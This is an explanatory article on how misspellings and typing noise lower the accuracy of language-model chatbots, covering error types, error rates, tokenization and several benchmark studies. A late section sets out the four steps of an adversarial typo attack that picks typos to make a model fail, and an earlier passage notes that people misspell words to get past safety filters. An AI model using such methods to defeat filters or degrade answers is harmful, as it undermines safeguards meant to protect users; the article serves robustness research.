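# Misspellings and input noise in language-model chatbots: how they degrade answers and whether correction layers help

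## What input noise is and how a chatbot reads a misspelled word

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one small unit at a time. In a chatbot, a person types or dictates a question and the model produces an answer. People ask chatbots about homework, software, symptoms and medicines, often from a phone and often without rereading what they send. But researchers mostly test the models on questions with clean spelling and punctuation, so a test score may overstate how well a model answers the same question with two words misspelled. Developers also have to decide whether to correct a message before the model receives it.

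Input noise is any unintended difference between the message a user meant to send and the text the model receives. The user doesn't always cause it. A phone's autocorrect or a dictation program can turn a correct word into a wrong one.

A misspelling, one kind of input noise, is a wrong spelling from any cause, while a typo is specifically a slip of the fingers. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found no agreed definition in the research literature, where authors use "noise", "typo" and "spelling mistake" for much the same thing. The survey also takes from linguistics a distinction between errors, which come from not knowing the right form, and mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. This matters in practice because people can usually fix a mistake when they reread it, but can't fix a word they never learned to spell, such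 as "biopsy".

### Kinds of error

Patients wrote several of the examples below. *Texting Teens in Transition* (Rempel, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2014) analysed text messages between nurses and teenagers with heart disease, which included "shoul", "wwont" and "plead". *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* (Park, Hartzler and colleagues, 2015) found "byopsi" on a cancer forum. The swapped letters are a test case from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how models handle words split into pieces. The rest are illustrations.

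| Kind of error | Typed or transcribed | Intended | Would a dictionary flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | headavhe | headache | Yes |
| Swapped letters | develpoment | development | Yes |
| Missing letter | shoul | should | Yes |
| Doubled letter | wwont | wont (won't) | Yes |
| Missing space | mychest | my chest | Yes |
| Phonetic misspelling | byopsi | biopsy | Yes |
| Real-word error | plead | please | No |
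| Wrong keyboard layout | ghbdtn | привет (Russian "hello") | Yes, but it resembles no English word |
| Dictation error | ileum (part of the gut) | ilium (hip bone) | No |

The last column shows whether software can notice an error without weighing the context. One message read "Can u plead get me the information", with "plead" in place of "please". Rempel and colleagues suggest that autocorrect misses such errors because they are themselves correctly spelled words. Typing in the wrong keyboard layout garbles every word of a message, but each wrong letter stands for exactly one right letter, so a program that recognises the problem can reverse it mechanically.

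Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, built seventeen artificial input changes, six for the keyboard and eleven for the voice. Four of the keyboard changes match rows of the table: a neighbouring key, swapped letters, a doubled letter and a missing space. A fifth adds a neighbouring letter beside the intended one, as when a finger hits two keys at once, and the sixth is a control that replaces letters at random. None of them imitates typing with the wrong keyboard layout. Dictation can change a message in more ways than mishearing words. Some of the voice changes imitate what a plain transcript contains: fillers such as "um", numbers written as words, lost capitals and punctuation, and homophones. Others imitate newer dictation tools that use a language model to tidy or shorten what the speaker said before passing it on. The chatbot then receives a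 paraphrase, which can be spelled perfectly but omit something the speaker said.

Different kinds of writers also tend to make different combinations of errors. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) models several kinds of user. A second-language learner presumably chooses wrong words and phrases as well as wrong letters, while a careless writer combines informal phrasing with misspellings. Software that corrects only spelling would leave any wrong words or informal phrasing unchanged.

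### Ordinary error and deliberate distortion

Some people misspell on purpose. Sperduti and Moreo describe writers who disguise words to get spam or abuse past automatic filters. Researchers also distort text to find out what breaks a model. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) presents an attack that uses only mistakes a typist might make, such as hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter ("floop" for "flop") or adding an extra space. Each typo looks accidental, but the method selects typos for the damage they do.

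That selection makes the results hard to apply to everyday use. An attacker can try many typos and keep one that produces a wrong answer, while accidental typos can fall anywhere, including in words the question doesn't need. A large drop in accuracy under attack therefore shows what can happen in the worst case but is a poor guide to the average message. The subject here is ordinary errors, which Hu and colleagues call "systematic and benign".

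Deliberate misspellings that are not meant to do harm fall between the two. A member of the cancer forum wrote "hooooooot flash", presumably to stress how bad it was, and the teenagers wrote "u" for "you". Neither is input noise under the definition above, because the writer meant it. The model still receives an unusual string of letters, and a program that corrected "hooooooot" to "hot" would delete the emphasis.

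### Edit distance

Researchers measure the size of an error by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, allows a program to insert, delete or replace a character, at a cost of 1 each. To compute it, let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of the typed word and the first j letters of the intended word. The starting values are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, because turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

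d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two letters match and 1 if they do not. The three terms stand for deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. For "from" typed in place of "form", the values are:

| | (start) | f | o | r | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
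| o | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell holds the distance, 2. But the typist made only one slip, swapping two adjacent letters. A variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts such a swap as a single change, which gives 1. Hu and colleagues use this variant for their keyboard errors. "Byopsi" is at distance 2 from "biopsy" on either measure because the swapped letters are not adjacent.

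Edit distance counts the character changes between two spellings, regardless of how much they affect the meaning. "Docotor" is one edit from "doctor", and "ileum" (part of the small intestine) is one edit from "ilium" (part of the hip bone), but only confusing the second pair could mislead a reader about which part of the body is meant.

### How often people make these errors

Nobody can be certain what a writer meant to type in free text, so the largest studies give people sentences to copy. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) collected fifteen sentences each from 37,370 volunteers who typed on their own phones between September 2018 and January 2019. They calculated the error rate by dividing the Levenshtein distance between the shown and typed sentences by the length of the longer one. On average, 2.34% of characters were still wrong when a volunteer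 moved on to the next sentence. Of these errors, 55.6% were substitutions, 33.3% omissions and 11.1% insertions. A 2018 study of physical keyboards used the same method and found an error rate of 1.17%.

These are shares of characters, while experiments with chatbots usually report noise as a share of words. If errors fell independently on each character and words had five characters, the 2.34% rate on phones would mean mistakes in roughly 11% of words, and the 1.17% rate on computers would mean mistakes in roughly 6%. The true shares are probably lower because errors cluster, with a skipped word adding several edits and a swap adding two.

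The figures from the copying task are biased in other ways too. The correct spelling stayed on the screen throughout, so these rates measure slips and almost no ignorance of spelling. The participants were volunteers who came to a website for testing typing skills, and their average age was 24. Only 19% of those who began the test finished it, and the researchers excluded anyone who left more than 25% errors. Some people also made far more mistakes than most, which the average doesn't show.

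Search queries are closer to chatbot questions, because people write them alone and may not know the right words. In *Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries*, Jadhav, Andrews and colleagues (2014) examined searches that led people to the Mayo Clinic's health website between June 2011 and May 2013. About 12% of queries contained at least one misspelling. When the researchers counted each distinct query only once, regardless of how often people searched for it, the share rose to about 31%. Queries from phones and tablets were slightly less likely to contain misspellings than those from computers, and the researchers suggest that automatic completion and speech recognition may have reduced misspellings overall.

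The queries averaged about three words, or about five when each distinct query is counted once. If every faulty query contained one misspelled word, about 4% of all words and 6% of the words in distinct queries were misspelled. The method can make these estimates too low or too high. Jadhav and colleagues checked each word against a combined general and medical dictionary of 275,270 entries, which misses every misspelling that forms another word and can flag correct names or new drugs that the dictionary lacks. They also used only the million most frequent queries of each month, so unusual misspellings were less likely to be included.

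Messages between patients and staff show a lower error rate, though the evidence is much thinner. Rempel and colleagues recruited teenagers aged 15 to 17 in Canada from January 2011 to May 2012 and made contact by text with thirteen of them. Typing errors occurred in 11 of the teenagers' messages and 5 of the nurses'. Exchanges averaged 28 messages, so about 16 in 360 messages, or one in 23, contained an error. Even if the messages averaged only five words, fewer than 1% of words contained a typing error. Six of the sixteen errors were wrong words that a dictionary would accept. This is what one would expect of text that has already been through autocorrect, but sixteen errors are too few to establish a pattern. Missing punctuation was far more common, with the teenagers leaving out 245 full stops and commas.

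Palin and colleagues, however, report a field study in which twelve people used a special phone keyboard for 28 days and left 1.98 uncorrected words per typing session of about 34 keystrokes. At five or six keystrokes a word, that is roughly three words in ten. This is a poor basis for a general rate, because the group was tiny and the count may include names and slang that the writers intended.

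The evidence on misspellings in clinicians' notes is only comparative. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that found patients misspelled medical terms at a significantly higher rate than clinicians did, but they don't give either group's rate.

There seems to be no published count of typing errors in recent chatbot logs, which would be the most relevant figure. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* states that chatbot users frequently mistype but gives no number. Older data may overstate or understate the current error rate. Keyboards have improved, but chatbot messages are longer than search queries, and people may type less carefully when they expect the machine to understand them.

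The available rates suggest that an ordinary message has errors in between 1% and 10% of its words, with some users well above that. Hu and colleagues vary the share of words with a typing error from 6% to 100%, so only their lowest rates resemble normal use. The source of the errors also matters, because a synthetic test can have a realistic number of errors but an unrealistic mixture of them. Sperduti and Moreo distinguish natural misspellings, which occur in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates by rule. In a third, hybrid kind, a program inserts real misspellings from a list into clean sentences.

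### How text becomes tokens

Software called a tokenizer cuts a user's message into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model receives these numbers instead of letters.

The tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT models build on byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression method. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) describes how it repeatedly merges symbols that often appear next to each other and adds each result to the vocabulary. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", which can later merge with "e" to form "the". After many thousands of merges, most of the common words have their own tokens, but rare words do not.

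When a message arrives, the tokenizer applies what it has learned:

1. It divides the text into chunks, roughly one per word.
2. If a chunk is already in the vocabulary, the GPT tokenizer takes it whole.
3. Otherwise it starts from the smallest symbols and applies the learned merges until no further merge fits.
4. It passes the numbers of the resulting pieces to the model.

Other tokenizers differ in the third step. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) compares byte-pair encoding with WordPiece, which takes the longest matching piece from the front of the word, and Unigram, which picks the most probable division. All three can split an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, so a misspelling never stops the process, but it does change the resulting pieces.

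*From Tokens to Words* gives a worked example. The researchers took words that form a single token and introduced one small error into each, which split the words into two to five tokens. For "development" the results were:

| Text | Change | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| development | none | development |
| develoment | one letter missing | de / vel / oment |
| develpoment | two letters swapped | de / vel / p / oment |
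| develfopment | one letter added | dev / elf / op / ment |

The last row shows how poorly edit distance predicts the change in tokens. The misspelling keeps all eleven letters of "development" in order and has an edit distance of only 1, but four tokens, including "elf", replace the original one. With the extra letter, the chunk no longer matches its vocabulary entry, and letters that the learned merges would have joined are separated. Merging therefore stops early, at fragments such as "oment" that rarely play this role in the training data. This splitting into more tokens, or less familiar ones, is called fragmentation, and Hu and colleagues found that accuracy falls as fewer of a question's original tokens survive.

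Tokenizers can split even correctly spelled words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) shows a tokenizer that divides "bury" into "b" and "ury", and "Ostriches" into four pieces. A rare drug name probably reaches the model in fragments even when the user spells it correctly, in which case a typo replaces some fragments with others.

Spaces also affect tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that many pairs of tokens differ only in a leading space. A tokenizer with such pairs has one number for "chest" after a space and another for "chest" attached to the previous word. Typing "mychest" instead of "my chest" can therefore change the tokens even though every letter is right.

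Real-word errors, such as typing "form" for "from", leave no such trace. Both words are common, so a tokenizer will normally have an entry for each. The model therefore receives a familiar token for a word the user did not mean, and it can detect the error only from the rest of the sentence.

### The path of a message

Between the user's fingers and the answer on the screen, a message may pass through five stages:

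keyboard or microphone → correction layer (optional) → document search (optional) → language model → safety filter

The order varies between products, and a safety filter may check the user's message, the model's answer or both. An error can have a different effect at each point.

Phones already correct some text as people type. In the study by Palin and colleagues, autocorrect changed an average of 8% of the words typed by people who used some typing aid. Those who used autocorrect alone left about as many errors (2.4% of characters) as those who used no aid (2.3%), but typed faster, at 43 words a minute against 35. The comparison shows that text from a phone with autocorrect still contains errors, but not how autocorrect affects any one person's typing, because fast typists may be more inclined to use it.

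A correction layer is software between the user and the model that changes or flags suspected errors. Sperduti and Moreo describe spelling correction as a common first step in industrial systems whose core is designed for clean text. The layer can remove an error before it affects the answer. It can also make a false correction, either by changing a correct word or by replacing a wrong word with another wrong one. If the layer passes on only its own version, the model gets a clean sentence with no sign that the user wrote something else.

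Some chatbots search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find, along with the question. A misspelled drug name can fail to match the right page, so the model may have to answer from irrelevant passages, even if it would have understood the misspelling without the search. Jadhav and colleagues warn of the same problem in ordinary web search, where a misspelling may lead users to incorrect or irrelevant information.

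An error affects the model by changing the tokens it receives. It can also affect later answers, because a chatbot usually sends the model the earlier conversation again with every new message. A wrong word in the first question is still in the input when the user asks the fifth.

The safety filter checks for content that needs special treatment, such as a request for dangerous instructions or a message from someone in crisis. Some people misspell words on purpose to get past the filter. A person in distress could get past it with a typo, and would then miss the response it is meant to trigger.

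An experiment that feeds misspelled questions directly to a language model tests only one of these stages. It leaves out autocorrect, which removes some errors and adds others, and any failures in the search or the filter, so users of the finished chatbot may get better or worse answers than the experiment suggests.

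## Experiments with simulated typing errors: how much accuracy falls

Researchers usually measure the effect of input noise by testing a model twice on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), once with the questions as written and once with errors that a program has inserted. The two versions differ only in these errors, so a fall in the score should come from them. When about one word in ten contains an error, published results range from no measurable loss to a loss of more than 30 percentage points, and one model has results near both ends of that range.

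### The same question, clean and noisy

For question i, let Yᵢ be 1 if the model answers the clean version correctly and 0 if it does not, and let Y′ᵢ be the same score for the noisy version. The change in accuracy over N questions is:

Δ = (1/N) Σ (Y′ᵢ − Yᵢ)

Each question counts toward the change in accuracy as −1 if the typing errors turned a right answer wrong, +1 if they turned a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. If the errors turn 16 of 200 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, although 13% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

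When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. The models always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling was not the cause. The researchers attribute the flips to hardware that processes questions in batches and adds numbers in a varying order, which presumably leaves tiny rounding differences that can tip a close choice between two tokens. A study that reported only the share of changed answers would count many of these flips as effects of typos. They mostly cancel out in Δ because they go in both directions.

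### Small losses in HIVE

Hu and colleagues tested their collection of input changes, HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), on five open models, which anyone can download. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). The questions came from six benchmarks. GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k contain arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, the first of science and the second of common misconceptions. For each model, the researchers drew five random samples of 200 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, where they used all 164. They added keyboard errors only to the question text and left the answer options, formatting instructions and numerals unchanged.

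| Keyboard error | Relative change, all six benchmarks | GSM8K (points) | TruthfulQA (points) | HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter (control) | −5.9% | −5.1 | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| Neighbouring key | −5.0% | −4.2 | −4.1 | −1.5 |
| Swapped letters | −2.8% | −1.9 | −2.8 | −1.1 |
| Extra neighbouring letter | −2.1% | −1.3 | −3.0 | −1.3 |
| Doubled letter | −1.4% | −0.6 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
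| Missing space | −0.9% | −1.0 | −1.3 | +0.3 |

The first results column gives the geometric mean, across six benchmarks, of noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy. A fall from 60% to 57% is 3 points but a 5% relative loss, so relative losses look larger, especially for weak models. Accuracy falls most with errors that replace a letter, and less with the four kinds that keep every original letter. Some losses are too small to distinguish from zero, such as the average of 0.6 for doubled letters on GSM8K, where results varied by about 2.5 points between models and draws.

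GSM8K has been public for years, so a model may have been trained on its problems, and typos might lower accuracy only by disrupting recall of memorised solutions. This can be tested with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and GSM1k, which consists of newly written ones. Neighbouring-key errors lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on GSM8K, 4.1 on GSM-Symbolic and 2.7 on GSM1k. Most of the loss remains when the model can't have memorised the problem, but the smaller drop on GSM1k means that recall may explain some of the loss on GSM8K.

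In HIVE, the six kinds of text that imitate speech lowered accuracy by a relative 9.7% on average, compared with 3.0% for the six keyboard changes. The loss was 7.4% for a casual transcript with fillers and false starts and 4.1% for a prepared talk. The largest loss, 24.1%, came from transcripts that a language model had compressed into textbook style. Some of these rewrites had changed the question, and the loss fell to 14.9% when Hu and colleagues counted only those that an automatic judge rated as equivalent to the original. The loss was 6 to 7 points larger for spoken-style text than for keyboard changes on arithmetic and programming, where the model has to construct an answer, but there was no difference on the multiple-choice tests.

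The researchers also read 20 arithmetic problems that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved in written form but not when they were rewritten as casual speech. In 11 of them, the model dropped a fact or attached it to the wrong thing. For example, it treated a limit of 1,000 plays for each DVD as a limit for two DVDs together. In another 3, the rewrite had changed the meaning, so the model answered a different question. None of the 20 failures was an arithmetic error.

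### How the loss grows with the number of errors

Hu and colleagues tested two models on three benchmarks, varying the share of words with typing errors and making one to three edits in each affected word. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error, then fell. When every word contained an error, the two reported losses on GSM8K were 30.5 and 39.7 points.

An ordinary message, with errors in perhaps 1% to 10% of its words, would lie on the flat part of this curve. But the curve is an average over many questions, so it could stay flat even if an occasional typo ruined the answer to one of them.

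The loss of accuracy also depends on how the errors are distributed. Three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%, although the total number of edits was similar (60 and 50 per hundred words). A reader can usually work out a word with one wrong letter from its context, but may not be able to work out a word with three. The kind of edit matters even more. When 15.7% of all characters had changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4.

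### Much larger losses in a similar test

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much larger drops in accuracy at error rates where HIVE shows almost none. Their program changed one character in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (choosing the sensible way to do an everyday task) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). They repeated each test with three random draws. They also tested two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, on 100 questions per benchmark.

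The table shows the change in points when 10% of words contain an error. The first figure in each cell is for neighbouring keys and the second for swapped letters.

| Model | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −6.6 / −4.9 | −17.0 / −19.8 | −18.6 / −22.4 | −7.5 / −21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.1 / −8.2 | −17.2 / −12.8 | −12.0 / −13.9 | −18.0 / −27.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −11.6 / −8.9 | −14.4 / −15.2 | −6.6 / −7.7 | −12.1 / −19.6 |
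| Qwen3.5-9B | −7.5 / −6.6 | −16.7 / −17.1 | −17.0 / −15.5 | −13.9 / −27.6 |
| GPT-4o | −8 / −5 | −14 / 0 | −6 / −1 | −4 / −18 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | −11 / −1 | −16 / −7 | −6 / +3 | −4 / −15 |

Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of the clean GSM8K problems, 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and 56.9% with swapped letters. Even with errors in only 5% of words, Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.4 points there from neighbouring-key errors and 15.6 from swapped letters. With errors in 30% of words, the open models scored between 23% and 37% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. Fillers such as "um" made hardly any difference. Hu and colleagues found a relative loss of 4.4% from fillers, but they inserted one after every fourth token.

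Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and both used GSM8K, so the choice of models and questions can't account for much of the disagreement.

### Did the typos change the numbers?

HIVE leaves numerals unchanged because a typo in a number can change the question. In one of its sample problems, Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week, each with 30 sheets, and the question is how many sheets he uses every month. The answer is 240, assuming four weeks in a month. If a swap turned 30 into 03, a model that read this as 3 would get 24, and the scorer would mark it wrong even though 24 is the correct answer to the altered question.

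The swaps in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues did alter numbers, and the paper describes no protection for digits. They analysed 237 correct GSM8K answers. When a swap had altered a numeral in the problem, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when none had. They also note that a spelling checker cannot detect a damaged numeral, because it is still a valid numeral. They do not say whether the neighbouring-key errors changed digits too.

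The results in the table fit this explanation. Swapped letters did less harm than neighbouring-key errors in every model on BoolQ, while the order varied on PIQA and HellaSwag. On GSM8K, where the numbers determine the answer, swaps did more harm in all six models. The difference was largest for GPT-4o, which lost 18 points to swaps on GSM8K and no more than 5 on any other benchmark. In HIVE, where numerals were protected, swaps did less harm on GSM8K, lowering accuracy by 1.9 points compared with 4.2 for neighbouring-key errors. Altered numbers may therefore explain most of the accuracy the commercial models lost to swaps in arithmetic.

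Typos in numerals can't explain all of the losses, however. Even when no numeral was hit, a third of the smaller models' right answers became wrong, and the open models lost 7 to 22 points on PIQA and HellaSwag, which contain little arithmetic. Errors outside the question may also have contributed. Hu and colleagues kept the answer options and instructions unchanged, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe errors in the words of the prompt and don't mention leaving any part of it out. The options in PIQA and HellaSwag are phrases or whole sentences, so a good share of the typos could have landed there.

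The paper's results also vary widely between experiments. The table lists the points that Llama-3.1-8B lost on GSM8K in these experiments, all with errors in 10% of the words.

| Experiment | Questions | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 1,000 | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| Comparison with harmless extra words | 500 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Attempts at repair | 100 | 16 | 14 |
| Replacing internal word representations | 100 | 38 | not tested |
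| Restoring internal attention patterns | 100 | not tested | 34 |

Zhu and colleagues state that the repair experiments used different subsets of questions and different prompt templates, but they don't explain the rest of the spread. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the second row is 13 and 27 points below the first, and the margin of error for a difference between two accuracies is about 6 points with 500 questions. Unreported details of the set-up evidently matter at least as much as the error rate. The main results are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary typing errors lower accuracy, although they show that a model can fail badly under some conditions.

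Protecting the digits isolates the harm from misread words, which most of these studies are designed to measure, but it also leaves out the errors people make when typing numbers. A user who types 500 mg instead of 50 mg has asked a different question, and a model can detect the error only if the dose looks implausible. An experiment that reported errors in words and in numbers separately would show both effects.

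### A generator modelled on human typing

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a typo generator based on each language's keyboard layout. It chooses a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, places typos more often in the middle and end of the word, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. It skips numbers, whether written as digits or words, so that altered values don't distort the scores. Typos are added only to the benchmark question, not to the instructions. Volunteers judging English sentences accepted an average of 10 out of 15 from MulTypo as natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from a generator that ignored the keyboard.

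The researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on reading comprehension, logical inference, factual knowledge, arithmetic and translation. With one typo per ten words, the instruction-tuned versions lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their score in relative terms. The loss shrank as model size increased in Gemma (from 9.9% to 3.7%) and OLMo (from 9.5% to 4.3%), but not in Qwen. Neither instruction tuning nor worked examples in the prompt made the models more resistant to typos.

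These averages cover up to twelve languages, and the results differ greatly between them. The table gives the relative change for the eight languages with enough test material.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
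| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

The English row is much closer to HIVE than to the main results of Zhu and colleagues. Losses tend to be larger in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, though Greek is an exception. Models were probably trained on less text in some of these languages, and so on fewer of their typical misspellings, but accuracy also falls in Russian, which is well represented in training data. The comparison is rough because not every benchmark exists in every language. A drop can also be small because the score was already low with clean text. OLMo, which was trained mainly on English, scored only 20.3 in Bengali before any errors were added.

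MulTypo may understate the harm that real typos do. The researchers took mistakes that Wikipedia editors had corrected and inserted them into the same benchmarks at the same rates. Gemma-3-4B scored higher with MulTypo's errors than with the real ones in 13 of 15 comparisons. In arithmetic, it scored 53.8 with MulTypo's errors and 53.3 with real ones at a 10% error rate, but 38.8 and 16.4 at 70%. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Artificial typos at ordinary rates therefore seem to represent real ones fairly well in arithmetic, but results at extreme rates depend heavily on how the typos are generated.

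### Languages typed through conversion software

Japanese writers usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and software converts it into Japanese characters, so one wrong keystroke can damage much more than one character. Someone who wants 参加 ("participation") types "sanka", but swapping the last two letters may produce 三亜k, which means nothing.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models of 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions, with simulated typing errors in 10% of the eligible characters or words. Average accuracy on the clean questions was 60.9%. Swapping two keystrokes lowered it by 4.7 points, and replacing one with a wrong keystroke lowered it by 6.7. Choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike lowered it by only 0.4 points, and typing an English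 word with Japanese conversion switched on did not lower it.

The result for sound-alike words is similar to HIVE's, where English homophones such as "weak" for "week" lowered accuracy by 0.4% in relative terms. Both tests were mild. HIVE used at most three such substitutions per question, and Mibayashi and Ohshima replaced only a tenth of the words that matched a prepared list. A multiple-choice question also gives the model many other clues. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that real-word errors are harmless when the wrong word is the name of a drug.

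Typing errors in Chinese are similarly hard to simulate. Zhu and colleagues report that "keyboard" errors reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chinese arithmetic problems from 94% to 64%. But they created the errors by replacing characters with others that have nearby numbers in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. Most people type Chinese by sound, and characters with nearby numbers need not sound alike or be close together on any keyboard. The drop therefore reflects the effect of arbitrary wrong characters and has little bearing on typing. Zhao and colleagues left Chinese out because they had no realistic model of how people mistype it.

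### Second-language English

Many people write to chatbots in a language they are still learning and also make typing errors. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the two together. A program rewrote standard questions in the style of beginners in English with eight different first languages, and MulTypo then added typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

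At the 10% rate, typos alone slightly lowered the accuracy of three of the four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.2 fell from 85.7% to 84.9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 from 83.6% to 81.6% and Qwen2.5-7B from 69.2% to 68.6%. The fourth model, LLaMA-3-8B, appears to have dropped from 69.2% to 58.7%, but its clean score is identical to Qwen's, so the baseline may be wrong. On HellaSwag, typos alone lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, far less than Zhu and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

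Beginner's English was much more damaging than typos. It lowered accuracy by 19 to 22 points on GSM8K and by 10 to 12 on HellaSwag. To see whether the two problems add up, Liu and colleagues calculated

δ = (loss from second-language English + loss from typos) − loss from both together

A δ of zero means the losses add, and a positive δ means they overlap. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU with an Arabic speaker's English and 70% typos, the separate losses are 16.9 and 4.9 points and the joint loss is 21.6, so δ is 0.2 points. The paper reports an average overlap of about 11 points for this model, but its accuracy figures don't support this, since at the 70% rate the separate losses sum to within 1.5 points of the joint loss for all eight first languages. LLaMA-3-8B does show an overlap if its baseline is right, since its separate losses are 20.6 and 19.1 points and its joint loss is only 26.9. On GSM8K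 the average δ across models was close to zero.

These losses probably overstate the difficulty for a typical second-language writer. The researchers chose the lowest proficiency level partly to make the effect as visible as possible. Automatically rewriting a question in a beginner's vocabulary may also remove a technical term it depends on, which again changes the question. Still, the comparison suggests that testing only spelling would miss most of what goes wrong for someone with very limited English.

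### Random typos and typos chosen to do harm

Before most of these experiments, the best-known results came from deliberate attacks. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* reported in 2024 that a single changed character lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%, and that eight changes lowered it to 19.2%. The attack builds up the errors one at a time:

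1. It calculates which words of the question have the most influence on the model's output.
2. It makes a batch of copies, each with a random typo in one of those words.
3. It keeps the copy that makes the model most likely to reply that it can't answer.
4. It starts again from that copy, until it has made the planned number of edits.

The same paper includes a comparison with random typos, which is more informative about everyday use. The figures are the points lost after four edits, averaged over three benchmarks.

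| Model | Random typos | Chosen typos |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.6 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.6 | 9.7 |

The chosen typos did 5 to 21 times as much damage. The program selected the typos for Vicuna-33B by testing them on Mistral-7B, so the damage was not due only to a peculiarity of one model.

The same model can fail much more often when an attacker selects the typos than when they occur at random. Suppose one random typo in twenty spoils an answer. A user who makes a single typo has a 5% chance of a spoiled answer. An attacker who can test twenty typos independently has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of finding at least one that works.

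The effect of a typo also depends on where it falls. Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems with an added irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the needed part and by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when they were in the irrelevant sentence. The needed part presumably includes the numbers, so some of the 21-point drop may again come from altered quantities. Accidental typos can fall in either part, whereas attackers target the influential words.

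Four random edits in a question of about 40 words put errors in up to 10% of the words, so the losses of 0.3 to 2.6 points in the table are roughly comparable with the other English results at that rate. They agree with HIVE, MulTypo and most of the figures from Liu and colleagues. For English questions with their numbers intact, the most plausible loss is between zero and a few points.

### Larger and newer models

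Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because researchers can run them cheaply hundreds of thousands of times. Hu and colleagues warn against treating the size of the losses in HIVE as an estimate for a leading commercial assistant. Larger models usually did better in the same test. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by only 1 point on GSM8K and BoolQ, but swapped letters lowered it by 13 points on GSM8K when digits could be swapped too.

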